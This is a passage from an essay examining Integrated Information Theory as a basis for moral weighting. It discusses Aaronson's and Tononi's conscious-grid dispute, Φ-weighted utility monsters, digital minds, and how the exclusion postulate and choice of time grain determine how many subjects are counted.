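His main example is a system that holds a list of n numbers. It treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. If the numbers are 3, 2 and 1, for instance, the polynomial is 3 + 2x + x², and its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 11 and 18. Changing the 3 to a 4 changes all three values, to 7, 12 and 19. Every output depends on every input, so a lot of information crosses between the parts wherever we split the system. (In Aaronson's version the numbers start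 again from 0 after reaching a large prime p, much as the hours on a clock do.)

Aaronson calculated that a slightly modified version of the system has a Φ of (n/2) · log₂ p, half the information it holds. With n at about 10^14, its Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain. But the system only evaluates polynomials, which CDs and DVDs also do to correct errors. In the original system, every split tied for weakest, which left Φ undefined. Oddly, Aaronson had to make the system less integrated to get a high value.

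Aaronson argues that sparse wiring can integrate information too, in answer to the objection that each logic gate in a physical machine has only a few connections. In an expander graph, each gate may have as few as three wires, but any group of gates on one side connects to a larger group on the other, until it reaches all of them. The gates can all be of one simple type, such as XOR gates, which output 1 if an odd number of their inputs are 1. Feeding the outputs back in as inputs answers the objection that the system has no feedback.

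Aaronson thought existing computers could handle a list of 10^14 numbers. But in IIT, Φ depends on the hardware, so running the program on an ordinary computer wouldn't create the utility monster. Someone would have to build the network out of physical gates and wires.

### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi replied in an essay that Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that even a flat square grid, with each gate connected only to its neighbours, would be conscious too. Aaronson put the Φ of a grid of n gates at about √n, so a grid would need about 10^28 gates to reach a Φ of 10^14. On the 2023 definition of Φ, a far smaller grid might reach that value.

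Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that we need clear cases to know what we are talking about. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would conclude that it wasn't measuring temperature. Similarly, whatever "consciousness" means, it must apply to people who are awake and not to walls. Aaronson suggested using different words for the ordinary notion and IIT's.

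That suggestion matters more for moral weights than for the science. We could let Tononi use the word "consciousness" for whatever Φ measures. But the claim that welfare counts in proportion to how much of it is experienced seemed plausible because we were thinking of our own experiences. If the grid has something else, we would need a new reason to care about it.

Tononi also appealed to IIT's axioms and postulates. Aaronson was more certain that his toaster isn't conscious than he was of any postulate, and he couldn't find a derivation showing that the postulates lead to Φ rather than some other quantity. He also asked why the definition of Φ kept changing if the postulates determined it, and it has changed twice more since then.

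Their sharpest disagreement was about the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, compared with the cortex's 16 billion. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Tononi counted this as a success for IIT, because the cerebellum seems badly wired for integrating information. Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum didn't have a separate consciousness. He argued that if we can dismiss that idea as implausible, we can dismiss the idea of a conscious grid for the same reason.

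Tononi's evidence is stronger than this suggests. It goes beyond intuition, because patients without a cerebellum can tell us that little has changed for them. But their reports only show which parts of a brain contribute to a person's experience. No comparable evidence supports extending the conclusion from brains to grids, and the utility monster's entire moral weight depends on that extension.

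Finally, Tononi tried to make the idea of a conscious grid less strange. He argued that even a blank wall gives us a richly structured experience of space, and that a grid has the causal relationships to account for such an experience whether its gates are on or off. Aaronson objected that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall does not. He also pointed out that a rope looks structured too, but a single line of gates would not be conscious because its Φ is tiny.

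The rope objection no longer fully applies. On the 2023 definition, Mayeux's ring, a line of units joined at the ends, is a complex with an enormous Φ. This means the theory treats ropes and walls more alike, but also that utility monsters are easier to build.

In the 2014 exchange, Tononi held that the grid is conscious. In a later talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) asked whether a big enough grid would be to humans as humans are to bacteria, and summarised Tononi's answer as yes. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, spells out the implication that a simple grid with ten times your brain's Φ would have ten times your "amount" of consciousness.

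### A monster that does nothing

Nozick's monster at least enjoys what it takes from us. The grid doesn't need to enjoy anything in particular, or think, or want anything. It doesn't even need to change. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, describes a grid of XOR gates that are all at 0. Since an XOR gate with only zeros coming in puts out another zero, the grid stays as it is forever, but on Aaronson's simplified measure its integrated information is still about √n. (Under the revised φs the gates would have to be a little unreliable, so one would occasionally flip.)

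Giving Nozick's monster more resources would make it happier, but this need not be true of the grid. We could add a billion gates to the grid without changing its welfare level, and the weighted sum of welfare would still go up because the grid's weight would rise. If Φ measures the amount of experience, the extra gates at least create more of some faint pleasure, but if Φ is a multiplier of moral status, they only make the being that feels the pleasure more important.

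Readers of Aaronson's post soon raised the moral question. Sid K suggested asking Tononi whether he would rather see someone destroy a grid of XOR gates or a living human cerebellum. Will answered that the grid would experience only two-dimensional space, and that this implied nothing about whether it could feel pain. He asked readers to imagine a person who could only ever experience staring at featureless walls. We might accept that this person was conscious, he argued, and still not feel that we owed them anything. Sid K then wondered what difference it made to call the grid conscious if that didn't affect how anyone should treat it.

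For the Φ-weighted sum, it makes a difference only if the grid has a welfare level other than zero.

### A lattice and a city

Suppose a power station can supply either a city of a million people or a large lattice of gates. All the numbers are invented. Each person has a weight of 1, and their average welfare is 0.5 with electricity and −0.2 without it. The lattice has a weight of 10^12. With power, its welfare is 0.000001, a millionth of the way from neutral to the best it could feel, and without power it isn't a subject.

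Each hour of power for the city adds 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 to the sum. Giving that hour to the lattice instead adds 10^12 × 0.000001 = 1,000,000 and subtracts 200,000 for the people in the dark city. The total is 800,000, which is more than 500,000, so the lattice should get the power.

| Lattice's welfare | Hourly total if the city gets the power | Hourly total if the lattice gets it |
|---|---|---|
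| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 800,000 |
| 0 | 500,000 | −200,000 |
| −0.000001 | 500,000 | −1,200,000 |

If the lattice's welfare is exactly zero, the city should get the power, even if we raise the lattice's weight to 10^100. If its welfare is slightly negative, running it for an hour is as bad as putting a million people through an hour of the worst possible agony. The two uses of the power station are equally good when the lattice's welfare is 0.0000007. People can't rate their own pain to within a millionth of the scale, and nobody knows how to rate a lattice's welfare at all.

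Unless we are certain that the lattice feels nothing, a large enough lattice will still outweigh the city. Suppose we are 99.9 percent sure that it feels nothing, and give a 0.1 percent chance that its welfare is 0.000001. Its expected contribution is then 1,000 an hour, and the city keeps its power. If someone enlarges the lattice until its weight is 10^15, the expected contribution rises to a million an hour, and the city loses its power again.

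We could answer that the lattice is just as likely to feel slightly bad as slightly good, so the two possibilities cancel out at any size. This assumption is reasonable while we know nothing about the lattice's valence. But if we put the chance of a good feeling at 0.11 percent and of an equally bad one at 0.1 percent, a lattice with a weight of 10^16 would again outweigh the city. IIT has no account of valence that could justify or rule out such a small difference.

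An engineer might be able to add pleasure to a lattice that has none. Suppose researchers discover which small circuit produces a mild pleasure, and the engineer wires it into the lattice so that they form a single complex. If the weight is the Φ of the whole complex, it multiplies the mild pleasure by 10^12, although nearly all of that Φ comes from the experience of empty space. This is the same problem as the toothache in the crowded market, on a much larger scale. Counting only the pleasure's part of the structure would again require deciding where that part ends.

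### Beings that benefit more, and beings that are many

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe machines with enormous claims on our resources without relying on Φ. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, they define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being, and a "super-patient" as one whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status. The lattice is a super-beneficiary if Φ measures the amount of experience, and a super-patient if Φ multiplies moral status.

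Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Some produce more welfare from the same resources. For example, if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Others make welfare more intense. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal gains it nearly as much. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as strong as those pains.

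These minds could gain from our help because they would enjoy things or have desires we could satisfy, and most moral theories would recognise such a claim. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one digital mind outweighing us with a great many doing so together. The lattice is clearly a case of the first kind, though it is the least appealing beneficiary.

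Shulman and Bostrom come closest to discussing the lattice when they consider the size of minds. If welfare grows faster with size than cost does, we get the most welfare for a given cost by building a few giant minds, and if it grows more slowly, by building vast numbers of tiny ones. It would be a surprising coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. They also suggest that a larger, "more conscious" mind could contain more pleasure even if the pleasure was no more intense, which is the argument from amount.

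Much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as everyone else and have the same moral status. This counts against using Φ as a moral weight for large hardware, because the early visual areas are part of the grid-like tissue where IIT's proponents expect the highest Φ. If that tissue matters so little to a person's moral status, it is hard to see why a huge artificial version of it should matter so much.

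Jeff Sebo's *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023) considers the opposite case, in which ants have less welfare than humans on average but more in total. Classical utilitarians should then prefer a large population of ants to a small population of humans, other things being equal. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion, after Parfit's repugnant conclusion, a similar result about large human populations.

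Sebo adds a version for beings that probably aren't sentient. Nematodes are microscopic worms with about 300 neurons. Even if each has only a tiny chance of feeling anything, and would feel very little, there may be so many of them that their expected welfare exceeds ours. Sebo calls this Pascal's bugging, after Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger promises ever larger rewards until it seems rational to hand over the money.

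A weight equal to Φ would probably solve the problem of ants and nematodes, because Φ grows so steeply with the number of units that they would have almost no weight. But it would worsen the problem of small probabilities, because the planet can hold only so many nematodes, whereas a few extra units can multiply Φ enormously, as in Mayeux's ring.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept his conclusions in theory but can avoid some of them in practice, because we know very little about how to improve an insect's life and because humanity, if it survives, may later help far more beings than it could now. We know even less about how to make a lattice feel better, but we could increase its weight, and so the sum, just by adding gates. The appeal to human survival would protect only as many people as were needed to build and maintain the lattice.

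### Four ways to respond

Someone could accept the conclusion and give the lattice the power. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, gives a reason to take this seriously. If human minds count for more than insects' because they are more sophisticated, it looks self-serving to deny that still more sophisticated minds could count for more than ours. Likewise, someone who uses Φ to rank the farmer above the hen can't drop it when a lattice ranks above the farmer.

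But the review is about possible future beings that surpass us in things we already value, such as reason, emotional depth and social life. In the published version, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong mention exterminating humans in favour of "ecstatic supercomputers" as an idea that goes beyond what even deep ecologists usually suggest. The lattice has a weaker claim than those supercomputers, because it isn't ecstatic.

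Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* offers another defence of accepting such results. He imagines an unkillable being that lives for a very long time and suffers terribly at every moment. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. If nobody owns the resources yet, it seems right to give them all to the monster, so it is not absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's. Chappell suggests that Nozick's case seems worse either because we can't really imagine unlimited happiness or because we think benefits matter more to those who are badly off.

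This is a good defence of utilitarianism against Nozick, but it does little to support the lattice's claim to priority. We side with Chappell's monster because its suffering is so terrible. If the lattice's welfare is −0.000001, its discomfort is too faint for a person to notice, and the people in the dark city are much worse off before any weighting by Φ. The lattice becomes the worst-off being in the world only after we multiply welfare by Φ, and whether we should do that is the question at issue.

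Others will reject IIT. Aaronson had serious reasons to do so that have nothing to do with ethics, but the power station example adds no further evidence against the theory. A theory of consciousness isn't false because its truth would be inconvenient for a city, and people who dislike the result could instead reject the claim that weight should equal Φ. Thinking IIT unlikely also isn't enough to avoid the result. At a probability of one in a million, the expected contribution of a lattice with a weight of 10^18 would still be a million an hour.

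The most natural response is to deny that the lattice has any welfare. This fits IIT, which treats pleasure and pain as features that an experience can lack, and an experience of empty space doesn't seem to include either. A person who stares at a blank wall eventually gets bored because they would rather be doing something else, but a lattice has no preferences. However, this response works only if the lattice's expected welfare is exactly zero, either because it certainly has none or because the possibilities of positive and negative welfare cancel out exactly. It also doesn't resolve the case of the engineer with the pleasure circuit.

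The remaining option is to limit what we may do to increase the sum. If people have a right to their electricity, nobody may take it from them to run a lattice, however much good that would do. This protects the city, but it doesn't settle what to do with resources that nobody owns yet. A government could send the power from a new plant to the lattice without violating anyone's rights. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could also have strong claims to public money and natural resources on many views that aren't utilitarian.

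It would be simpler never to build the lattice. On the view that morality is about making existing people happy, not creating happy people, nobody loses anything if it never exists. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version of this view would also give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Sebo points out that utilitarians could drop the requirement to maximise, which would make it permissible not to build it. The world would still be worse without the lattice by the Φ-weighted sum.

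Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Judged by total welfare, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom expect a future economy with digital minds to be vastly richer than today's, so humans could also do very well. But the proposal assumes that welfare is roughly proportional to resources. Suppose a lattice of 10,000 units gives up one of them, or 0.01 percent, and its Φ grows with size at the rate Mayeux estimates for the ring. Its Φ would then fall by a factor of about 10^3010. For someone who weights welfare by Φ, leaving humanity that one unit would be almost as bad as not building the lattice at all.

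## How many subjects there are to count

In the sums so far, the subjects were given: a farmer, 1,000 hens, a million people in a city, a lattice. In practice, someone would have to work out which systems count as subjects, and this is hard even within a single human head. The whole brain is a candidate, but so are its left half, its cortex and each of its neurons. If every possible group of neurons counted, the farmer's head alone would contain more subjects than there are hens on Earth.

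IIT avoids this with its exclusion postulate, which implies that no unit can belong to two subjects at once.

### Finding the subjects

*System Integrated Information* sets out a procedure for dividing a network into subjects:

1. List every group of units, from single units up to the whole network, and calculate the φs of each.
2. Pick the group with the highest φs. It is a complex, and so a subject.
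3. Strike out every other group that shares a unit with it.
4. Go back to step 2 with the groups that are left, and continue until none of them has any φs.

Albantakis and colleagues give an example of a network with six units, A to F, in which A, B, E and F form a small lattice. Of the 63 possible groups of units, the lattice has the highest φs, 0.27, compared with 0.15 for the whole network. This makes the lattice a complex and excludes the 59 other groups that share a unit with it, including the whole network. Only C, D and the pair of them remain, and the pair forms a second complex with a low φs. Under IIT the network therefore contains two subjects, although from the outside it behaves like one well-integrated thing.

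When several overlapping groups could each qualify as one conscious thing, integrated information theory counts only the most irreducible of them as conscious. Albantakis and colleagues justify this by the principle of maximal existence, that "what exists is what exists the most". *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that, on this theory, the others exist at best from the perspective of some other conscious being.

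The principle is meant to match experience, since a person looking at a room doesn't also seem to have a smaller experience of only its left side. This is weak evidence against overlapping subjects, because the person wouldn't know if a part of their brain had its own experience of the left side. Early versions of IIT lacked the rule and allowed complexes to overlap, as *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) notes, so the same brain could have contained more subjects under those versions.

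### Chosen by φs, weighted by Φ

The procedure selects subjects by φs, but the proposal weights them by Φ. Mayeux describes the two quantities as "largely independent", so a group selected as a subject can have less Φ than a group it excludes.

Suppose we connect two of the copying pairs described earlier by a very weak link in each direction. On the 2023 definition, each pair has a φs of about 2. The four units together have a φs of almost zero, because cutting the weak links loses almost nothing, so the pairs count as subjects and the group of four is excluded. Each pair has a Φ of about 4. If we calculated Φ for the group of four anyway, we would get about 8, twice that of either pair, because it would contain the same distinctions and relations as the two pairs combined. Exclusion therefore barely changes the total Φ here.

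The loss can be far larger. Suppose a lattice of 40 units has a φs of 0.4, and one of its units has a φs of 0.49 by itself because of a strong connection to itself. The lattice then doesn't count as a complex, because it contains a unit with a higher φs. At best, the other 39 units form a complex. If Φ grows with size at the rate Mayeux estimates for the ring, losing one unit divides the lattice's Φ by about 760 billion. The excluded unit has a Φ of at most 2 ibits by itself.

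This makes the principle of maximal existence look odd as a guide to what matters. If Φ measures how much an entity exists for itself, we might expect the group with the highest Φ to count as the subject. Albantakis and colleagues can answer that a group has to be one thing before we can ask how much experience it has, and that φs measures how unified it is. This is a coherent reason for choosing subjects by φs, but that choice can exclude nearly everything that would be valuable if we weighted welfare by Φ.

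### Joining two brains

In *The Feeling of Life Itself*, Koch imagines connecting two people's brains with more and more artificial wiring, so that neurons in one affect neurons in the other. With only a few wires, each brain has a higher φs than the two together, and there are two subjects. At some point, adding another wire raises the joint φs above that of each brain. According to IIT, both people then cease to exist as subjects, and a single mind with two bodies replaces them.

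Suppose the two people and the joined mind are each at 0.5 on their own scales. The table shows what an hour adds to the sum just before and just after the decisive wire, with each person's weight set to 1.

| How we weight subjects | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Every subject counts equally | 1 | 0.5 |
| By Φ, if the joined mind has twice one person's Φ | 1 | 1 |
| By Φ, if it has a million times one person's Φ | 1 | 500,000 |

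If all subjects have equal weight, joining two happy people into one mind halves their total welfare. Joining two people in pain, at −0.5 each, would likewise halve their total suffering, even though the connection relieved no one's pain. Weighting by Φ gives a sensible answer if the joined mind has exactly twice the Φ of each person, but there is no reason to expect this. If Φ grows steeply with size, the joined mind would have far more than a million times the Φ of each person. Connecting two patients with backache would then turn a small amount of suffering into a catastrophe.

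The last wire hardly changes what any neuron does, so both mouths would go on describing the same backache as a second earlier. That counts against a defender who says the joined mind contains that much more pain. The joint group's Φ was also nearly as high before the wire, but it didn't count because the group's φs was slightly too low. The sum therefore jumps because we can now count the joint group, although the brains have barely changed.

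Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million fibres between the two halves of the cortex. In laboratory tests, a patient often can't name an object shown only to the right hemisphere, but can pick it out with the left hand. In daily life the patient usually talks and acts like one person. IIT implies that there are two subjects if each half now has a higher φs than the two together. Nobody has calculated these values, and the two halves are still connected below the cortex.

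If the patient does become two subjects, equal weights imply that the operation doubles the welfare in the patient's head, whatever it does for the seizures. We could then do a lot of good by operating on healthy, happy people. Steep Φ-weights imply that each half counts for almost nothing compared with the original brain, so a nurse would have almost no reason to relieve the patient's pain after the operation. Both results are hard to believe. The patient's family would presumably care about the pain as much as before, and the fact that the two hands disagree in a laboratory seems a poor reason for them to care less.

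Bridging also occurs naturally. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue connecting their thalami, and each can reportedly sense some of what the other sees or feels. Exclusion rules out the possibility that some of this tissue contributes to the experiences of two overlapping minds. A shared neuron would have to belong to one twin's complex or to neither, unless the twins were a single subject. The twins have different preferences and argue with each other, so most of us would count two people. That count is consistent with IIT as long as each twin's own complex has a higher φs than any group that spans both.

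### Crowds inside a skull

Under IIT, a neuron might be a subject if it were alone in a dish, but it isn't one when it is part of a person's main complex. The farmer's neurons therefore don't count as additional subjects.

However, exclusion doesn't guarantee one subject per brain. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the main complex may lie mostly towards the back of the cortex, and that the remaining regions might split into many far smaller complexes. If the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons formed complexes of 1,000 neurons each, there would be 69 million of them. If these complexes felt anything pleasant or unpleasant, and each had the same weight as the person, their combined welfare could outweigh the person's.

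Albantakis and colleagues think that the links between groups of cortical neurons may break down in early deep sleep, which would explain why consciousness fades. If the main complex splits into thousands of small ones, the number of subjects increases as the sleeper loses consciousness.

If every complex counted equally, the fragments of a sleeping brain could together count for more than an awake brain. Weighting by Φ would make the fragments count for almost nothing, which is one of the better arguments for giving Φ some role. But any other measure that gave very simple subjects very little weight would do the same. We could also assume that the fragments have no pleasures or pains, but IIT offers no way to check.

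As Barrett and colleagues point out, the list of conscious patches of matter will also typically keep changing, because φs depends on the system's current state. We can still total the welfare without knowing whether this moment's complex is the same subject as the last one, by adding up the welfare of each moment separately. But anyone who wanted to give each person an equal share of something would need to know which complexes belonged to the same person.

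### Nations and distant cables

The same procedure applies to groups of people, such as a country, because citizens affect one another's brains. At present, a country's φs is almost certainly lower than that of its citizens. Speech and writing carry very little information compared with the signals inside a brain, so cutting the links between people loses little information per possible connection. But if people connected their brains through implants, the φs of the whole network might one day exceed that of its members.

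In the United States, one subject would then replace about 340 million, though people's behavior might not change. If every subject had equal weight, nearly all human welfare in the country would drop out of the total, whereas steep Φ-weights would make the country a utility monster.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, argues that exclusion only swaps one set of counterintuitive implications for another. We no longer have to say that a conscious nation could be made of conscious people, but we must accept that beings who are broadly alike in behaviour, self-reports, sophistication and evolutionary history can differ radically in whether they are conscious.

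His objection is especially strong when a tiny change elsewhere ends someone's consciousness. Suppose a woman's main complex has a φs of 10, and a worldwide network that includes her brain has a φs of 9.99. An engineer on another continent plugs in a cable, which raises the network's φs to 10.01. The woman finishes the sentence she was saying, and her neurons fire just as they would have without the cable, but she is no longer a subject. If she had a toothache, she still asks for a painkiller, but the sum no longer includes an entry for her pain.

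IIT's proponents deny that behaviour shows whether something is conscious, so they don't accept that the woman must still be conscious because she keeps talking. They could also say that the cable is less trivial than it looks, because it matters only once engineers have tied her brain into an extraordinarily integrated network, much as a single vote can decide an election only if the other votes are almost evenly split.

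The second reply explains why the case is so far from ordinary life, but a single cable still determines whether a subject exists. A small margin can also decide an election, but the loser continues to exist. If welfare depends on experience, the theory makes the ethics of plugging in the cable depend on a difference of 0.02 ibits that nobody involved could detect.

### Does consciousness depend on the neighbours?

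The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch raises a related problem in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (2019). Under exclusion, whether a being is conscious also depends on whether some overlapping system has a higher φs, whereas we normally think it depends only on what the being itself is like. Two women could have identical brains in identical states, and one could lack consciousness because she was part of a more integrated network while the other was conscious because she was not.

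Mørch argues that this isn't a problem for IIT alone. Almost any theory of consciousness has to reject at least one of three claims:

- Consciousness is intrinsic, so it doesn't depend on a system's surroundings.
- Conscious systems don't overlap.
- More basic properties of a system make it conscious.

The three claims conflict because a brain without one of its neurons has nearly all the basic properties that make the whole brain conscious. If those properties are enough for consciousness, the slightly smaller system should be conscious too, and there would be two overlapping conscious systems. To avoid this, we have to say that the smaller system isn't conscious because it is part of a larger one, but then whether it is conscious depends on its surroundings. Mørch suggests that IIT's best option may be to give up the claim about basic properties and treat consciousness as fundamental.

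Proponents of IIT answer that they use "intrinsic" in another sense. Albantakis and colleagues mean that an experience exists for the one who has it, and that a conscious system must have causes and effects within itself. They don't mean that nothing outside the system could affect whether it is conscious. They calculate with the surrounding units held fixed as background conditions, and changing those conditions can change the result.

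That clears IIT of contradicting itself, but it doesn't help much with welfare. If the two women are in equally severe pain by every measure of their brains, a doctor would need a good reason to treat only one of them. The larger network around the other woman doesn't seem like a good reason, unless we are already sure that exclusion is true. Even people sympathetic to IIT have reasons to modify the exclusion postulate. *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* suggests doing so as one way to reconcile the theory with a view on which everything physical has some consciousness.

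### When nobody wins

The procedure can also end in a tie. *System Integrated Information* says that if two or more overlapping groups share the highest φs, they exclude each other, because none of them is definite.

In a small example using the 2023 definition, units A, B and C are all on. A will be on next if B and C are both on now, while B and C each copy A. The pair AB, the pair AC and the group of all three each have a φs of 2. Because these groups overlap and tie, all of them are excluded. No remaining group has any φs, so the network contains no subject. If C becomes slightly unreliable at copying A, the φs of AC and of the three-unit group falls below 2. AB then has the highest φs and becomes a subject, because C, which is outside it, works less well.

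*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* describes a similar problem of scale. If a brain had equal maxima of Φ at the level of neurons and at the level of whole lobes, the exclusion postulate wouldn't determine which was the seat of consciousness.

Exact ties require perfect symmetry, and no brain is perfectly symmetrical. Albantakis and colleagues also list the treatment of ties among the choices still open to revision. So exact ties aren't a serious practical problem. Near-ties are more troubling, because the rule counts only the winner, even if it wins by a millionth of an ibit, and measurement error could easily exceed that.

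### Counting without exclusion

We could drop exclusion and let minds contain other minds. One such view is the conscious subsystems hypothesis, on which brains have parts with their own experiences that the person can't report. The argument for it is that some parts of a brain would be conscious if they worked alone, and that a part that would be conscious alone is still conscious inside a larger brain. The first premise is compatible with IIT, but the second contradicts exclusion.

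Suppose that every 220 million neurons, about as many as a hen has, support one subject. A human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would then contain about 391 subjects. If they all fared as well or badly as the person seemed to, and counted equally, the farmer's loss of 0.5 in the earlier example would count as about 195. The hens' benefit was 200, so the reform would only just be worthwhile. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 4 percent chance would expect about 17 subjects in the farmer's head, so the farmer's loss would count as about 8, far less than the hens' benefit.

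There are good reasons to keep that chance low. A piece of cortex with as many neurons as a hen's brain isn't wired like one, and most functionalists would say that what matters is the wiring's role in perception, feeling and behaviour. The parts might also have no pleasures or pains, or might not share the person's mood. If very small systems can be conscious, mites and ants are more likely to be conscious too, so the hypothesis doesn't simply favour humans.

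Without exclusion, IIT would produce a much longer list of subjects, because groups of units can overlap in many ways. A network of 40 units has about 1.1 trillion possible groups, and each extra unit doubles the number. If even a small share of these groups had some φs and all of those counted equally, their number would outweigh every other factor.

Weights that rise steeply with Φ would shrink the influence of the small groups but cause a problem with large ones. A farmer's household has some φs as long as its members affect one another, and so do the village and the country. Each larger group has roughly the combined Φ of its members, as the two copying pairs did, plus whatever their connections add. The farmer's toothache could then be counted for the farmer, the household and the village. Exclusion prevents this, so people who want to weight welfare by Φ need it more than people who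 count every subject equally.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts that there is a correct list of subjects. In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, he argues that minds have blurred edges and lie inside one another, so utilitarians have to decide how to divide up the world before they can add anything. On this view, whether a joined pair of brains counts as one mind, two or three is partly a choice by whoever is counting. This avoids sudden jumps in the facts, but the total then depends on that choice, and people who disagreed about whether to join two brains could each pick the division that supported their side.

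The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a way to avoid the jumps while keeping a definite count. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), he argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, even though they feel identical. Otherwise, torturing someone would add no pain to the world if an exact duplicate were already in the same agony elsewhere. The count is the same under IIT, because each separate brain is its own complex.

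Bostrom then considers cases between one brain and two, and suggests that the number of identical experiences can be a fraction. An hour of one and a half experiences at a level of −0.8 would add −1.2 to an equally weighted sum, compared with −0.8 for one experience and −1.6 for two. As two duplicate brains gradually became one, the total would change gradually too. His argument doesn't directly cover Koch's two people, because their experiences differ. It also can't simply be added to IIT, because in IIT a group of units either is a complex or isn't.

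## Time steps, clock speed and experience per second

So far, t in the Φ-weighted sum has meant clock time, so an hour of power for the lattice and an hour of power for the city both counted as one hour. This works as long as all subjects run at about the same speed, but electronic circuits change state far faster than neurons. IIT assigns Φ to a system in a single state, so anyone who weights welfare by Φ must decide whether a subject that passes through more states in a second has more experience in that second.

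### Choosing a grain

We can describe a brain as atoms, as neurons or as columns of neurons, and we can follow it in steps of a microsecond or a tenth of a second. The same goes for a chip. According to IIT, only the description with the highest φs matters for consciousness.

Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, found that a coarser description of a system can have more integrated information than the finest one. This effect, called causal emergence, happens in systems whose small parts are noisy, or in which many different states lead to the same next state. Treating several parts as one unit can cancel some of the noise and merge states that have the same effect, so the current state determines the next one more fully. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, also found causal emergence with other measures of causation, so it doesn't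 depend on IIT's formulas.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, worked out how to calculate φs for larger units in IIT 4.0. Their smallest example has two units, A and B, which are both currently off. If both are on at one step, each has a 95 percent chance of being on at the next. Otherwise the chance is 5 or 6 percent. The pair has a φs of 0.005 ibits, because B's signal makes almost no difference to A while A is off.

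Now treat the pair as one large unit that is on only when A and B are both on. If it is on, it stays on with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If it is off, it stays off with a probability of more than 0.99. The large unit's φs is 0.788, roughly 150 times the pair's. Two bigger examples go the same way:

| Small units | Highest φs among the small units | Large units | φs of the large units |
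|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.788 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 2 | 1.004 |
| 8 | 0.135 | 2, with a time step twice as long | 1.118 |

In the last example, the eight units form two mirror-image halves. Each half becomes a single unit whose state depends on one of its four parts over two steps. Such units are called black boxes because the description ignores most of what happens inside them. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) had already shown in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* that black boxes could have higher Φ than their parts under an earlier definition of Φ.

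Parts can count as one larger unit only if together they have a higher φs than any single part or smaller group of parts. In another of Marshall and colleagues' examples, each small unit has a φs of 0.024 alone, but two neighbours with a very weak link have only 0.005 together, so they can't count as one unit. Earlier versions of the theory didn't apply this test to the units themselves, which would have allowed a large unit made of parts that don't affect one another.

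Nobody could find the best grain of a brain by trying every option. A large unit is either on or off, and there are many ways to decide which states of its parts count as "on". For two parts over one step there are 14, and Marshall and colleagues tested them all. For four parts over two steps, as in the eight-unit example, there are about 10^77. In that case they showed that a coarse description beats every fine one, but not which coarse description is best. (The revised φs from Mayner and colleagues would also change the figures, since a unit that is more than 99 percent certain to stay off can now have almost no φs.)

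### What the grain does to Φ

The grain determines how many units a subject has, and therefore how large its Φ can be. The eight small units could have up to about 5.8 × 10^76 relations, but if they are counted as two large units, the maximum is seven. Choosing the grain with the highest φs can therefore raise φs about eightfold while eliminating nearly all of the Φ the system could have had.

This could change any ranking of species. Suppose the units of a human's main complex are minicolumns of roughly 100 neurons each. The cortex's 16 billion neurons would then make at most 160 million units. If a hen's units were single neurons, its 220 million neurons could give it more units than the human. At the rate Mayeux estimates for the ring, the hen's Φ would have almost twice as many digits as the human's. There is no reason to think that hens and humans differ in this way, but the ranking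 depends on the grain of each brain, which nobody has measured.

### Φ is not a rate

Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the brain's units are minicolumns, the time step might be about 30 milliseconds. People perceive two flashes as simultaneous when the gap between them is shorter than roughly that. A step of that length would also explain why we see movement in a film shown at 30 frames a second but don't experience single neurons firing. On their account, a change in when those neurons fire affects experience only if it switches some large unit on or off.

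In *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) found that a normalised version of Φ peaked at a time step of about 5 milliseconds in fruit flies. This is only indirect evidence about the right time step, because IIT now uses a different measure, φs, to choose it. If this figure and a human time step of about 30 milliseconds were both right, a fly would go through about 200 time steps a second and a person about 33.

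IIT leaves open whether the fly's extra steps should count. Φ is measured in ibits, not ibits per second. If Φ is like a lamp's wattage, which is a rate of energy use, we should multiply it by clock time. If it is like the number of pages in a book, which doesn't grow with time, we should multiply it by the number of states.

### Three ways to count a second

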